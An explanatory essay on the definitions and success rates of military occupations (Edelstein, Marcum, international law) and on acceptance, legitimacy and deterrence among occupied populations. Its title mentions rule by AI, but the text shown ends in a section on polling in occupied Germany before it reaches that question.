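# When military occupations succeed, and whether the same conditions could hold for rule by AI

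## What a military occupation is

A military occupation is the control of a territory by a foreign power that has no recognised right to own and govern it as part of its own state. The Allied armies in northern France from 1815 to 1818 were occupiers in this sense, as were the Germans in Norway from 1940 and the Americans in Japan from 1945 and in Iraq from 2003. Israel has occupied the West Bank since 1967. Some occupiers want little more than a peaceful border, while others rewrite constitutions. The outcomes range from an alliance to a civil war, and for about two decades political scientists have compared occupations to find out why they differ.

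Any account of when military occupations succeed depends a good deal on which cases count as occupations. Lawyers and political scientists define the term differently because they use it for different purposes.

### The legal definition

For most of history, a conqueror who held a territory could keep it. The idea that an army could govern land without owning it developed in Europe in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, as states came to accept that force alone should not transfer sovereignty. Lawyers still start from Article 42 of the regulations attached to *Hague Convention IV* (1907), under which a territory is occupied once it is "actually placed under the authority of the hostile army". Land that the army cannot yet govern, or can no longer govern, is not occupied. Article 43 requires the occupier to restore public order and, unless absolutely prevented, to respect the laws already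 in force. Article 45 forbids it to make the inhabitants swear allegiance.

Lawyers usually interpret "authority" as "effective control", a phrase that appears in no treaty. The international lawyer Eyal Benvenisti defines occupation as a power's effective control over territory to which it has no sovereign title, without the consent of the territory's sovereign. In *Determining the beginning and end of an occupation under international humanitarian law*, Ferraro (2012) quotes that definition and draws three conditions from treaties, judgments and army manuals, all of which must be met. Foreign troops must be present without consent, they must be able to exercise authority in place of the local sovereign, and the sovereign must be unable to exercise its own.

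An occupying army does not need troops everywhere in the territory. One of the Nuremberg tribunals, in a judgment that Ferraro cites, found that German-held areas were still occupied even though partisans controlled whole sections of them at various times, because the Germans could retake any part whenever they wished. Control of the air alone does not qualify, because an absent army cannot keep order or run a hospital. Gaza is a hard case for the requirement that troops be present. Israel withdrew its troops from the strip in 2005 but kept control of the airspace and most of the border, and under the International Court of Justice's *Advisory Opinion of 19 July 2024* (2024) it still owes duties there in proportion to the control it retains. Ferraro had allowed for an exception of roughly this kind.

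Occupation in law is a question of fact and does not depend on how the occupier describes its actions. An occupier would otherwise escape its duties towards the inhabitants by calling itself a liberator or the rightful owner. Announcing an annexation therefore does not end the inhabitants' protection under Article 47 of the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949. Nor does it give the occupier title to the territory, since effective control must at all times be consistent with the ban on acquiring territory by force, according to the International Court of Justice's press release on its opinion (2024).

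Law for Palestine's *Thematic organisation of the International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion* reproduces a paragraph in which the Court held that annexation presupposes an intent to exercise permanent control. An occupier's plan to stay permanently can thus make its presence unlawful, but does not change its status as an occupier.

### A narrower definition, and its neighbours

The political scientist David Edelstein counts a case as an occupation only if the occupier intends from the outset to leave and return control to an indigenous government, though it need not name a date. His *Occupational Hazards* (2004) compared twenty-four completed occupations since the Napoleonic Wars, and much of the later debate starts from that list.

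This requirement separates occupation from annexation, which permanently incorporates a territory into the state that took it. It also separates occupation from colonial rule, though less cleanly. A colonial power may eventually leave, and may even say it is preparing the colony for independence, but it is often willing to stay as long as that takes. Edelstein thinks this difference is why occupation is so hard to do well. Both the occupier and the occupied want it to end quickly, but building enough stability for the occupier to leave takes years.

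Edelstein also excludes two kinds of cases for reasons unrelated to intention. The first is short interventions that involved little political control, such as the American ones in the Dominican Republic in 1965, Grenada in 1983, Panama in 1989 and Haiti in 1994. The second is territories under United Nations administration because, he argues, the population often welcomes the UN and sharing the burden among many states eases the pressure to withdraw. He is not entirely consistent about the second exclusion, since he lists Bosnia and Kosovo among the occupations still under way in 2004, when a UN mission was governing Kosovo. Benvenisti's definition, by contrast, expressly allows the occupier to be an international organisation.

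In *To Dictate the Peace*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Maryland, Marcum (2015) draws the same distinctions without relying on what anyone intended, by dividing sovereignty into two rights. Governance is the right to make and enforce rules for a territory, and ownership is a formal claim that the territory belongs to the state. A power that intervenes takes neither right, an occupier takes only governance, and a power that annexes or colonises takes both. To count as an occupation, an episode must also begin with force or the threat of force, and the occupier must want something political in return for leaving, such as an indemnity, disarmament or a new government. If the occupier formally claims the land within twelve months of the end of the fighting, Marcum treats the case as annexation.

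Marcum objects to Edelstein's definition because he thinks intentions are a poor basis for one. Leaders conceal their intentions and disagree about them, and a researcher who knows the outcome will be tempted to infer the intentions from it. Scholars still dispute what France meant to do in the Rhineland after the First World War, even though historians have studied that case closely. Marcum would rather include all the cases and then ask whether occupiers with larger ambitions do better or worse.

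Marcum counts the American army's rule of New Mexico and California as two occupations, but neither meets Edelstein's test. President Polk meant to annex both territories after the war with Mexico. Until Mexico formally gave them up in 1848, though, his officers governed them under Mexican law, and the Secretary of War insisted that conquest alone had not made them part of the United States.

### Kinds of occupation

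Occupiers also differ in what they are trying to achieve. Edelstein sorts them into four types and studies only the first two.

A security occupation is meant to stop a territory from being a threat, without remaking its political or economic system. Edelstein's example is the Allied occupation of the Rhineland after 1918, which was meant to keep Germany from becoming powerful again. France at first favoured an independent Rhineland, but none of the occupying powers ultimately hoped to install a particular government there. A comprehensive occupation is also meant to build a new political system and a working economy, as the Americans did in Japan and the four Allied powers did in Germany after 1945. Seventeen of Edelstein's twenty-four cases are comprehensive occupations and seven are security occupations.

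He insists that security drives both. He argues that great powers rebuild a country because they expect it to be safer for them once rebuilt, and he points out that the United States first meant to limit German and Japanese industry and began to encourage it only after the Cold War had started.

The other two types are collateral and caretaker occupations. In a collateral occupation, the occupier keeps the territory until it is paid. After the Franco-Prussian War, for example, 50,000 German troops stayed in six French departments until France had paid reparations. In a caretaker occupation, the occupier holds the territory until somebody settles who should have it, as Britain did in Eritrea and in parts of Libya and Somalia after the Second World War. Edelstein leaves both types off his list because he considers them different in kind. The distinction is not always clear, since the Allied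 army in France after 1815, which is on his list, also served to guarantee payment of an indemnity of 700 million francs. Four types may be too few for other purposes, and in 1984 the scholar Adam Roberts distinguished seventeen.

Occupations of every type also differ in who does the governing. Under direct rule the occupier replaces local officials and institutions with its own staff, while under indirect rule it governs through the local ones. The Hague Regulations, as Ferraro observes, were based on the assumption that the occupier would set up its own administration. The Allies came close to this in Germany in 1945. No German central government remained, and military governments ran the zones, though they relied on German mayors and clerks. In Japan the Americans kept the emperor, the cabinet and the ministries, and sent them instructions. Britain ruled Egypt through advisers to Egyptian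 ministers.

Most occupations mix the two. Marcum requires only that the occupier displace or limit the authority of the central government, and he finds that occupiers sometimes left regional and city governments in place and sometimes did not, depending on what they needed. The occupier's legal responsibilities are the same either way, even if it acts through a puppet government.

### Borderline cases

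The table applies the legal test and the two scholarly tests to five disputed cases. Both scholars wrote before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, so their entries for that case are inferred from their rules.

| Case | In law | Edelstein | Marcum |
|---|---|---|---|
| German-held France, 1940–44 | Occupation | Excluded: Germany meant to keep control | Included |
| Soviet-held Poland, Hungary and Romania after 1944 | Depends on whether local consent was real | Excluded: no clear end before 1989 | Included, with end dates from 1956 to 1958 |
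| American-held Philippines from 1898 | Occupation until Spain ceded its title | Included as a borderline case | Included |
| British-held Egypt from 1882 | No British title, but Egypt's ruler accepted the troops | Included | Included |
| Russian-held Ukraine | Occupation | Fails the test of intention | Fails the test of formal claim |

Edelstein's exclusion of German-held France may seem the oddest, since many people think of it first when they hear the word "occupation". But his reasoning is consistent. Germany did not plan to hand France back, and its rule looks temporary only because it lost the war. He excludes the Japanese conquests in Southeast Asia for the same reason.

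His reason for dropping Soviet-held Eastern Europe is weaker. He says it is hard to tell when these occupations ended, but that is a measurement problem and isn't evidence of what Moscow intended in 1945. Marcum does assign end dates. Those dates are debatable, given how much control the Soviet Union kept afterwards, but they show that a researcher could have included these cases.

The Philippines fit poorly under both Edelstein's definition and Marcum's rule. Edelstein's definition requires an intention to leave from the outset, which is hard to find here because American leaders argued fiercely in 1898 over whether to annex the islands. His evidence is that the United States became reluctant to stay after fighting Filipino insurgents, and that by 1907 President Theodore Roosevelt was calling the islands "our heel of Achilles", but this shows a later change of mind. Spain ceded the islands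 to the United States in a treaty signed in December 1898, four months after the fighting with Spain stopped. Under Marcum's rule, a formal transfer of ownership within a year should have removed the case from his list.

Egypt is similar. Edelstein treats British rule there as an occupation, and Britain did speak of leaving. But it stayed for decades, and it held Egypt as a formal protectorate from 1914 to 1922. Marcum says he regards protectorates as akin to colonies, yet he codes Egypt as continuously occupied from 1882 to 1936.

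The legal definition differs most from the other two in the case of Ukraine. Russia declared Crimea annexed in 2014 and four more regions in September 2022, during the war. Legally, its forces remain an occupying army in every part of Ukraine they control. A study that strictly followed Edelstein or Marcum would exclude the annexed regions, much as Marcum excludes the Baltic states, which the Soviet Union began absorbing as soon as its troops had taken them.

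Other researchers define occupation differently. *Concluding Conquest* (2017), a dissertation that criticizes the field for lacking a coherent definition, counts forty-two occupations begun since the end of the Second World War, thirteen of which were ongoing when it was written. Its two main cases are Indonesia in East Timor and Morocco in Western Sahara. Both occupiers claimed the land as their own, and neither case is on Marcum's list.

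### What the narrow definition does to the findings

Many cases are at stake. Marcum's data set holds 137 occupations that followed wars between states. Thirty-one are German, Italian or Japanese occupations that began between 1933 and 1944, and five are Soviet occupations of Poland, Hungary, Romania, Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia. Those thirty-six outnumber all of Edelstein's completed cases. The two counts are not exactly comparable, because Marcum often splits one country into several occupations, but the gap would not be trivial under any method of counting.

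The excluded cases also differ systematically from the included ones. Occupiers that mean to stay do not expect to hand power to another government, so they have less need of a future government's goodwill. Many of them relied on mass arrest, deportation and reprisal more heavily than most of the occupiers Edelstein includes. Excluding them removes most of the occupations that held by force, and so most of the evidence on whether force works.

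The definition also affects Edelstein's explanation of failure. He argues that occupations fail largely because the population grows impatient, costs rise, and an occupier that never wanted to be there leaves early. An occupier that regards the territory as its own is under much less pressure to leave. The definition also limits how he can test one of his proposed conditions for success, a promise to withdraw that the population believes. Every occupier on his list is supposed to have meant to leave, so he can compare promises that people believed with promises they doubted, but he cannot compare either with cases where the occupier made no promise because it had no plan to leave.

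Edelstein's approach suits his question. He was writing about Iraq in 2004 and wanted to know how an occupier that intends to leave can leave something stable behind. The German occupation of Poland is a poor guide to that. But the conditions he identifies are for occupiers that intend to leave, and his twenty-four cases cannot show whether an occupier that wants to stay needs them too.

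## How success is defined and how often occupations succeed

How often occupations succeed depends on how success is defined and which cases are counted, and scholars disagree about both. Edelstein and Marcum each judge an occupation by what the occupier gained from it, but at different dates, and they treat cost differently. Other researchers look at whether the occupied country became a democracy or stayed at peace, regardless of the occupier's aims. Several well-known occupations pass one of these tests and fail another.

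### Edelstein's standard and his results

Edelstein thinks occupiers mainly want security, so he counts an occupation as a success if the occupier's interests remain secure well after its troops have left and the result justified the cost.

He includes cost because occupiers seldom leave until they have created enough stability to claim some success, so a researcher who looked only at achievements would be too optimistic. The direct costs are money and lives. The indirect costs are harder to measure and include other uses the occupier could have made of its army and any new enemies it makes. The American presence in the Philippines, for example, gave the United States a base in the Pacific but also fed a rivalry with Japan. An expensive occupation can still succeed if it achieves enough, as he thinks the occupations of Germany and Japan did after 1945, while one that costs little still fails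 if it achieves little.

For each case he lists what the occupier wanted, what it achieved and where it fell short. He gives some credit for meeting lesser goals, since aims often shift during an occupation. He then weighs the results against the occupation's length and the number of troops, two rough indicators of the burden on the occupier, and rates the case a success, a failure or mixed. He rates Russia's occupation of the Ili region in western China from 1871 to 1881 as mixed. It took only about 2,000 troops and Russia handed the territory back peacefully, but the Russians gained little from ten years there.

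He does not say how much weight each item carries, and he admits that the verdicts are "inherently subjective". For example, he counts the American occupation of the Philippines as a failure and that of the Ryukyu Islands, south of Japan's main islands, as a success, though he describes both as lengthy and costly. The United States held each for more than twenty-five years and gained a military foothold in both. The different verdicts have some basis, since the Americans fought a major war against Filipino insurgents but met mostly passive resistance in the Ryukyus. Still, another scholar could reasonably have called the Philippines mixed. Edelstein argues that changing a few marginal verdicts would not alter his conclusions.

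By this standard, seven of his twenty-four occupations succeeded (29 percent), four were mixed (17 percent) and thirteen failed (54 percent). One of the failures, Israel's occupation of the West Bank and Gaza, was still under way when he wrote. Six of the seven successes date from the end of the Second World War and the start of the Cold War: Italy, the western zones of Austria, West Germany, Japan, the Ryukyus and North Korea. The seventh is the Allied occupation of France from 1815 to 1818.

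Nine of the seventeen comprehensive occupations were at least partly successful, against two of the seven less ambitious security occupations. Edelstein cautiously suggests that occupiers may be better off remaking a country than merely restoring order in it. His own list gives a reason to doubt this, because the advantage of comprehensive occupations comes entirely from the eight that began between 1943 and 1945. Seven of those eight were at least partly successful. Of the other nine, none succeeded fully and only two were mixed, a slightly worse record than that of the security occupations.

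In 2008 Edelstein extended the list to twenty-six cases in a book also called *Occupational Hazards*. He kept his definition of occupation and his central argument. He also examined occupation as part of grand strategy and warned governments tempted to occupy countries to fight terrorism. The two extra cases alone could not change the success rate much. It would be 27 percent if neither succeeded and 35 percent if both did.

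### Marcum's wider list

Marcum built his data set from the Correlates of War project's list of wars between states, a standard source in the field. He examined ninety wars between 1815 and 2003 and found that thirty-seven led to at least one occupation. For each war, he read about the belligerents' plans to see which territories they meant to seize, and treated each one as a separate possible occupation. He counts an occupation as beginning when the two armies stop fighting in the territory. He also requires the occupier to want something political in return for leaving, which excludes Russia's capture of Adrianople from the Ottoman Empire in 1829, because Russia gave the city back without asking for anything.

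The resulting list has 137 occupations, more than half of them in Europe. Splitting wars by territory can produce odd entries. The American war with Mexico counts as four occupations, though most people would call it a single American success. One of the four, in northern Mexico, is counted as a failure because holding the north did not make the Mexican government accept President Polk's terms. Polk then sent another army to take the capital, and that made the government accept them.

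Marcum's test is simpler than Edelstein's. He compares the occupier's main goals at the start with what it had secured by the end. Success can be a treaty, a new constitution, a paid indemnity or land that the occupier has absorbed without an immediate military challenge. The occupier fails if it leaves with nothing or if an enemy drives it out. It also fails if it settles for part of what it wanted, so many cases that Edelstein would call mixed count as failures.

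He judges whether an occupation succeeded as of the time it ended, for two reasons. First, as years pass, other causes affect what happens, and it becomes harder to attribute events to the occupation. Nobody would say that the Allies failed in France in 1818 because Prussian troops occupied French territory again in 1871. Second, he wants to avoid hindsight, because a researcher knows what happened next and the people who decided to leave did not. As a check, he notes that every success on his list lasted for at least a year after the occupation ended.

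A year is a short time. Germany's occupation of Luxembourg counts as a success because it ended with annexation in August 1942, even though Germany lost the country two years later.

Marcum also leaves cost out of his definition of success because, he argues, political goals and money can't be measured on the same scale. Yet he justifies counting partial compliance as failure by pointing to the cost of fighting the war and running the occupation.

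Three of his 137 occupations were still under way in 2014. Of the 134 that had finished, 54 succeeded, which is 40 percent. (He prints 41.6 percent, but his own counts give 40.3.)

### Why the two rates differ

The rates of 29 and 40 percent are fairly close partly by accident. Of the twenty occupations on both lists, Edelstein rates seven as successes and Marcum rates eleven. Marcum's test is therefore more generous on the same cases, even though he has no mixed category. They agree outright on fourteen, and the table gives the other six.

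| Occupation | Edelstein | His main objection | Marcum |
|---|---|---|---|
| American-held Cuba, 1898–1902 | Failure | The Americans had to return in 1906 | Success |
| British-held Iraq, 1918–32 | Failure | Popular opposition forced Britain out | Success |
| Soviet-held Austria, 1945–55 | Failure | Voters rejected communism and Moscow | Success |
| French-held Saar, from the end of the First World War | Mixed | Its people voted to rejoin Germany | Success |
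| British-held Palestine, to 1947–48 | Mixed | Decades of conflict followed | Failure |
| American-held South Korea, 1945–48 | Mixed | Much popular resistance; a firm alliance came only with the Korean War | Failure |

Marcum's overall success rate of 40 percent is nonetheless well below the 55 percent he finds among the shared cases, because his list includes many wartime occupations that Edelstein left out. Except for Luxembourg, all thirty-one German, Italian and Japanese occupations that began between 1933 and 1944 failed, mostly because the occupiers lost the war. Excluding these thirty-one raises Marcum's rate to 51 percent. Also excluding the ten territories that Germany and its allies lost in October or November 1918 raises it to 57 percent.

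It is hard to decide whether to count occupations that ended because the occupier lost a wider war. Germany lost Norway in 1945 because it lost the war, not because it had failed to win over the Norwegians, so we can learn little from the case about how to run an occupation. But occupations often end because the occupier loses a war it started, and nobody knows how these ones would have gone if the occupier had won. The familiar claim that most occupations fail is true of Edelstein's list, but it is true of Marcum's only if we include the occupations that collapsed with the losing side in the world wars.

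Success rates also varied by period. On Marcum's list, twenty-two of the thirty-three occupations that began before the First World War succeeded. Many of those occupiers had limited aims. Britain, for example, held the Persian port of Bushire for ten months in 1856 and 1857 to make Persia withdraw from the city of Herat and keep to its treaties. The Allies of the Second World War succeeded in eighteen of the twenty occupations they began between September 1943 and September 1945. Only three of the thirteen finished occupations that began after 1945 succeeded, all of them between 1967 and 1983: Israel's in the Sinai and the Golan Heights, and Turkey's in Cyprus.

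Both studies find a cluster of successes at the end of the Second World War. Almost all of Edelstein's successes belong to it, but two thirds of Marcum's come from other periods. A reader looking for what the successes have in common will therefore get a different answer from each list.

### Cuba and Egypt

The first American occupation of Cuba shows how much a verdict can depend on when the occupation is judged. In 1902 the United States handed power to a Cuban government but kept a legal right to intervene again. Marcum calls the occupation a success. Edelstein calls it a failure because order broke down four years later and American troops returned. Marcum wonders whether American leaders could have foreseen the trouble, and whether they would have left in 1902 if they had.

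He is right to worry about blaming occupations for distant events, but Cuba is a poor example. Edelstein argues that the American right to intervene gave the losers of the 1905 election a reason to stir up disorder, which would bring the Americans back. If he is right, the settlement of 1902 helped to cause the collapse of 1906, and a test that stops in 1902 misses the settlement's most important effect. Iraq raises a similar difficulty. Marcum records the British occupation as a success in 1932, but his own list has British troops occupying the country again in 1941.

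Edelstein and Marcum agree that Britain failed in Egypt, but the British historian Niall Ferguson, whose argument Edelstein reports, considers the occupation a success. It kept the Suez Canal open to British ships, and Ferguson thinks it improved the lives of Egyptians. He also recommends Britain's method of repeatedly promising to leave and then postponing its departure.

Edelstein accepts that Britain kept control of the canal and that Egypt gained some infrastructure. He replies that Britain might have been able to use the canal anyway, that the occupation lasted far longer and cost far more than any British leader expected, and that it left behind a nationalist movement hostile to Britain. They disagree mostly because Ferguson counts the benefits Britain enjoyed during the occupation, while Edelstein looks at what was left afterward.

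Edelstein assumes that an occupier that has rejected annexation ought to want to leave, so each additional year counts against the occupation. But a government that is content to stay may see those years as the occupation's purpose. Edelstein's standard doesn't work well for an occupier that gets what it wants by staying. Britain had access to the Suez Canal for seventy-two years, which is hard to call a failure if access was what it wanted.

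### Democracy and peace as measures

Much of the writing on this subject, especially in the United States, concerns "nation building" and treats a working democracy as the goal. *America's Role in Nation-Building* (2003), by James Dobbins and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, takes this approach. Edelstein reports its conclusion that success normally takes at least five years. *Forced to Be Free?* (2013), by the political scientists Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten, finds that changes of government imposed by foreigners rarely lead to democracy. Its cases only partly overlap with occupations, since a state can overthrow a foreign government without staying to govern.

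Edelstein thinks it is a mistake to judge occupations by whether they built a democracy. Many occupiers, such as Russia in Ili, never tried to, so it makes little sense to fault them for not doing so. In his view, even those that did try saw democracy as a means to security and would have accepted any government that did not threaten them.

One advantage of a democracy test is that an outsider can apply it without guessing what the occupier wanted or deciding how much a naval base is worth. It also seems fair when the occupier has promised democracy, as the United States did in Japan. In such cases the two approaches largely agree, because democracy is one of the occupier's own goals.

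They differ on other cases. Two of Edelstein's seven successes would fail a democracy test. In France the Allies wanted a stable monarchy and got one, and in North Korea the Soviet Union installed a communist government. The Philippines, which Edelstein counts as a failure, would look better, since the Americans eventually held democratic elections there. A democracy test can also give an occupier undeserved credit. South Korea became a democracy in the late 1980s, about forty years after the American occupation ended and after long periods of dictatorship.

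Another possible measure is peace. *Ensuring Peace* (2008), by Nigel Lo, Barry Hashimoto and Dan Reiter, examines how long peace lasts after a war and whether replacing the loser's government makes a difference. Peace is easier to date than democracy, but researchers still have to decide which countries the peace must be with. North Korea never attacked the Soviet Union, so the Soviet occupation counts as a success if only peace with the former occupier matters. It doesn't if peace with other countries matters too, because North Korea invaded the South less than two years after the occupation ended.

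### Success for whom

Edelstein and Marcum both measure success from the occupier's point of view. This suits their question, but the inhabitants would have judged some of the occupations differently.

North Korea is the clearest example. The Soviet Union wanted a friendly communist state there, and it got one in three years with about 100,000 troops. Edelstein and Marcum both count the occupation as a success. Edelstein's only reservation is that Kim Il Sung, whom the Soviets had promoted, became one of the more independent leaders in the communist bloc. For North Koreans, the result was a dictatorship that still rules them. Few people today would choose to have been born in the North rather than the South, yet neither scholar gives the American occupation of the South more than a mixed verdict.

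Soviet-held Austria is almost the reverse. The Soviet Union took some reparations out of its zone but could not persuade Austrians to adopt communism, so Edelstein counts the occupation as a failure. Austria became a neutral democracy, a good result for nearly everyone who lived there.

Marcum's list has more cases like North Korea because it includes the five Soviet occupations in Eastern Europe that Edelstein left out. Marcum counts all five as successes. He dates the end of the Hungarian occupation to May 1957, six months after Soviet troops crushed a national uprising.

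In West Germany and Japan, the occupations people remember best, both the occupier and the inhabitants did well. But an occupation can count as a success in either data set without benefiting the inhabitants, because neither scholar scores the outcome for them. Their acceptance may help explain why an occupier got what it wanted, but it is not part of the definition of success. For Marcum, an occupier that achieves its aims by frightening people succeeds as fully as one that achieves them with consent. The same is true for Edelstein, provided the cost stays low enough and the results last.

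## Acceptance by the occupied population

Edelstein does not consider the inhabitants when he judges whether an occupation succeeded, but they are a large part of his explanation for why occupations succeed or fail. He argues that an occupier gets the years it needs only if most people choose not to resist. Even a small nationalist minority can impose a greater burden than the occupier is willing to bear.

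Acquiescence means not resisting a ruler, whether out of fear or for any other reason. After Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956, most Hungarians went back to work, though few wanted the troops there. Acceptance is the narrower case of not resisting because one thinks the ruler's presence is necessary or beneficial. Yoshida Shigeru, Japan's prime minister for much of the American occupation, doubted its democratic reforms and was eager for the Americans to leave, but he valued their protection against the Soviet Union.

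Legitimacy is the belief that a ruler is entitled to be obeyed. Clear examples are rare among occupiers, who arrive by force. A better example is medieval Genoa, where feuding families gave the right to command to a hired governor, called a podestà. They hired him from another city, for a year at a time, so that no local clan would hold the office.

An occupied population may be equally peaceful whether it obeys out of fear, out of a need for protection, or because it believes the ruler has a right to command. The difference shows only when conditions change. Fear tends to fade once the troops leave, and acceptance like Yoshida's lasts only as long as the need for protection does. People who accept the ruler's right to command can be expected to obey even unpopular decisions.

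### Ruin and the need for help

Edelstein thinks an occupation is more likely to succeed under three conditions, the first of which is that the population recognises that it needs to be occupied. He thinks this usually happens after a war has wrecked the country's political, economic and social institutions. After such a defeat, people see that the old regime can no longer provide for them, so fewer remain loyal to it. The occupier can then weaken the regime further, as the Allies did by removing Nazis from office in Germany. People also can't rebuild alone, so they put up with foreign troops as a necessary evil.

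Ruin also affects the occupier, which may feel obliged to repair a country it has devastated and may fear that the country will become dangerous again if nobody repairs it.

He doesn't think the occupier has to replace all of the country's existing institutions. Keeping Japan's emperor, for example, reduced opposition to the Americans. It also helps if the country has resources of its own to rebuild with, because the occupier then pays less and can afford to stay longer.

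The table sorts his twenty-four cases by whether the population saw a need for the occupier's help.

| Help needed? | Success | Mixed | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Partly | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| No | 1 | 1 | 11 |

Five of the seven occupations in which people needed help succeeded, while eleven of the thirteen in which they did not need it failed. This is a strong pattern for so few cases, but there is reason to discount it. Four of those five successes (Italy, western Austria, West Germany and Japan) also faced an outside enemy that the occupier feared. Without such an enemy, only one of the three occupations in which people needed help succeeded. That was France after 1815, while the Rhineland after 1918 and Soviet-held eastern Austria were failures.

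Need is also hard to judge independently of the result. Edelstein concedes that his conditions are effects of success as well as causes, since people are more likely to see an occupation as necessary when it is going well. A scholar who already knows that the Japanese cooperated can easily conclude that they felt a need for help.

### Japan, Korea and the Rhineland

The United States occupied both Japan and southern Korea in 1945. Japan had lost a war that destroyed its cities and discredited its leaders. Korea had come through the war with little damage, and its people had just been freed from thirty-five years of Japanese rule. They wanted independence and saw no reason to accept another foreign ruler. Edelstein credits the Americans with considerable success in winning over the Japanese, while in Korea they met a good deal of popular resistance.

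The two occupations differed in other ways, however. During the war the United States had set up schools at Yale, the University of Virginia and elsewhere to train officers in the administration, language and history of Germany and Japan. In Korea the occupiers had unclear goals and poorly qualified leaders, and from the start they backed almost any anti-communist group, whether or not most Koreans supported it. By the time the occupiers left in 1948, they had alienated even Syngman Rhee, the conservative who became South Korea's first president. Better-prepared officers might have had an easier time, even among Koreans who did not want them there.

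The people of northern Korea had no more need of an occupier than the southerners did, and Edelstein codes both halves of Korea as "no" on this condition. Yet he counts the Soviet occupation of the north as a success, which suggests that an occupier can sometimes succeed without this kind of acceptance.

A population can also accept an occupation that does not succeed, as in the Rhineland. The American troops who marched into western Germany in 1918 expected hatred and found almost none. Edelstein quotes the US Army's official history, which describes this as one of the few invasions in which the conquerors felt most of the "hatred and resentment". He takes the friendly reception as evidence that a people ruined by war will welcome help.

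"Ruined" is a doubtful description of Germany in 1918. Germans were hungry and exhausted, and a revolution had just overthrown the Kaiser, but the western front had run through France and Belgium, and most German towns were still standing. Occupiers can evidently get a friendly reception without ruin on the scale of 1945. The reception didn't do the Allies much lasting good, though, because friendly Rhinelanders couldn't give them the peaceful government they wanted in Berlin. The occupation ended early amid disagreements among the occupiers, and Germany became a threat again.

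### Whether foreign rulers can earn legitimacy

The historian John Dower has argued that the American occupation of Japan had a more durable kind of acceptance than one based on need alone. In his view, the Japanese and their neighbours saw the occupation as legitimate because Japan had plainly been the aggressor and plainly needed rebuilding. Edelstein thinks people are more pragmatic, and call an occupation legitimate if it makes them safer and improves their lives, whatever they thought of it at first, but stop if it is badly run.

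The sociologist Michael Hechter has developed a similar idea into a general theory. *Alien Rule and Its Discontents*, a chapter of his book *Alien Rule* (2013), defines alien rule as the government of one cultural group by members of another. This definition covers colonies, occupations, multinational states, and even companies and families. In a later talk, *Legitimating Alien Rule* (2015), he argues that such rule can become legitimate to the extent that it is effective and fair. Effective rulers give people access to a growing economy and supply shared goods, such as public order, in a form that suits the local culture. Fair rulers follow the standards of procedural justice, which roughly means applying the same rules to everyone and deciding cases impartially.

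If he is right, foreign rulers can overcome the handicap of being foreign by governing well. His cases include Genoa, modern Iraq, Taiwan and Korea under Japanese rule, university departments run by outsiders, and stepfamilies. Taiwan and Korea are the most useful here because the same state ruled both and Koreans resisted it more. But Koreans may have resisted more simply because they had a stronger sense of the nation they had lost, since Korea had been a kingdom for centuries and Taiwan had been a Chinese province. Applying one theory to both empires and stepfamilies also risks stretching "legitimacy" to mean little more than getting along.

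Hechter does not think most foreign rulers meet his conditions. In *Conclusion*, the last chapter of his book (published online in 2014), he writes that rulers who come to exploit a territory will not gain legitimacy and will eventually face resistance. He adds that powers which occupy a defeated enemy are usually not "in it for the long haul", so they have little reason to invest in governing well. This is a problem for occupiers as Edelstein defines them, because their rule is temporary. A promise to leave may reassure the population, but a ruler who is about to leave gains less from governing well.

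Hechter also disagrees with Edelstein about the effects of destruction. Citing work by Goran Peic and Dan Reiter, he argues that resistance and civil war become more likely when a conquest damages a country's infrastructure, as in Iraq after 2003. Both could be right, since destruction may make people want help while also making it harder for anyone to keep order. An occupier that wrecks a country and then fails to provide that help would face both unmet needs and disorder.

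The hardest part of Hechter's claim to test is how much foreignness itself handicaps a ruler, because foreign rulers usually differ from native ones in other ways too, such as having just won a war. *The Legitimacy of Alien Rulers* (Horne, Ben-Nun Bloom and colleagues, 2016), which Hechter co-wrote, reports a laboratory experiment with American and Israeli college students that isolated a ruler's foreignness from the ruler's other characteristics. The experiment measured how far participants complied with alien and native rulers, and whether the power to punish made up for any disadvantage the aliens had.

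The students complied less with alien rulers than with native ones, and the power to punish did not close the gap. This is evidence that people hold foreignness against a ruler even when nothing else is wrong, and that the threat of punishment does not fully make up for being foreign.

The result is limited evidence about real occupations, because college students in a laboratory are not hungry or afraid, and no experimenter can threaten them with prison or execution. Compliance is also only an indirect sign of legitimacy, because people obey for many reasons. A penalty for foreignness is compatible with Hechter's theory, since he claims only that effective and fair government can make up for it. To test that claim, an experimenter would have to let people choose between a good foreign ruler and a bad native one.

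### Deterrence as a rival explanation

Germany and Japan after 1945 are the main examples of acceptance, and both were remarkably peaceful. In *Planning the Peace and Enforcing the Surrender* (2009), Melissa Willard-Foster doubts that gratitude or need fully explains this. She argues that scholars have paid far more attention to American aid and democratic reform than to American willingness to use coercion, and that people who treat the two occupations as models often overlook the prominence of "latent violence" in the opening period. The Americans were ready to deter and punish resistance, and in her view the peace can't be explained without this.

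The first ordinance of the military government in Germany listed offences that carried the death penalty, including sabotage and armed attacks on Allied soldiers. People who had recently lived through the bombing of their cities had good reason to take the threat seriously.

In a 2012 article in the US Army War College's journal *Parameters*, Cora Sol Goldstein argues that where occupier and occupied do not already share an ideology, an occupier can impose democracy only after a catastrophic military defeat. The American campaign in Afghanistan, by contrast, was a limited war that left the society able to fight back. Edelstein and Goldstein agree that devastation matters, but he thinks it makes people want help, while she stresses that it removes their capacity to resist.

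Most of the case evidence fits either explanation, even the contrast between Japan and Korea. By Edelstein's rough figures, the United States at first put 450,000 troops into Japan but only 25,000 into southern Korea. That is about four times as many soldiers per inhabitant in Japan, which stayed quiet. The Japanese may have resisted less than the Koreans because they needed the Americans more, or because they had many more American soldiers to fear.

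### What Germans told American pollsters

Opinion surveys might help show whether an occupied population accepts the occupation, since people can stay quiet without accepting it. From October 1945, the Office of Military Government, United States (OMGUS) regularly polled Germans in the American zone in the south of the country, and later in West Berlin and Bremen too, completing seventy-two major surveys in four years. The sampling was unusually good for the time because almost everyone needed a ration card and the pollsters could draw names from the lists. *Public Opinion in Occupied Germany* (Merritt and Merritt, 1970) brings the results together.

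If Germans accepted the occupation, one would expect most of them to have described it as necessary or at least tolerable. If only force kept them quiet, one would expect widespread resentment or a reluctance to say anything critical.

The survey answers from 1946 suggest considerable acceptance. About 62 percent of respondents in the American zone said the occupation was not a national humiliation for Germany, and 30 percent said it was. Later that year, the pollsters questioned 188 community leaders. Three quarters expected the Americans to stay at least another ten years, and about the same proportion thought they should stay as long as expected, though people in such positions had usually passed American screening.

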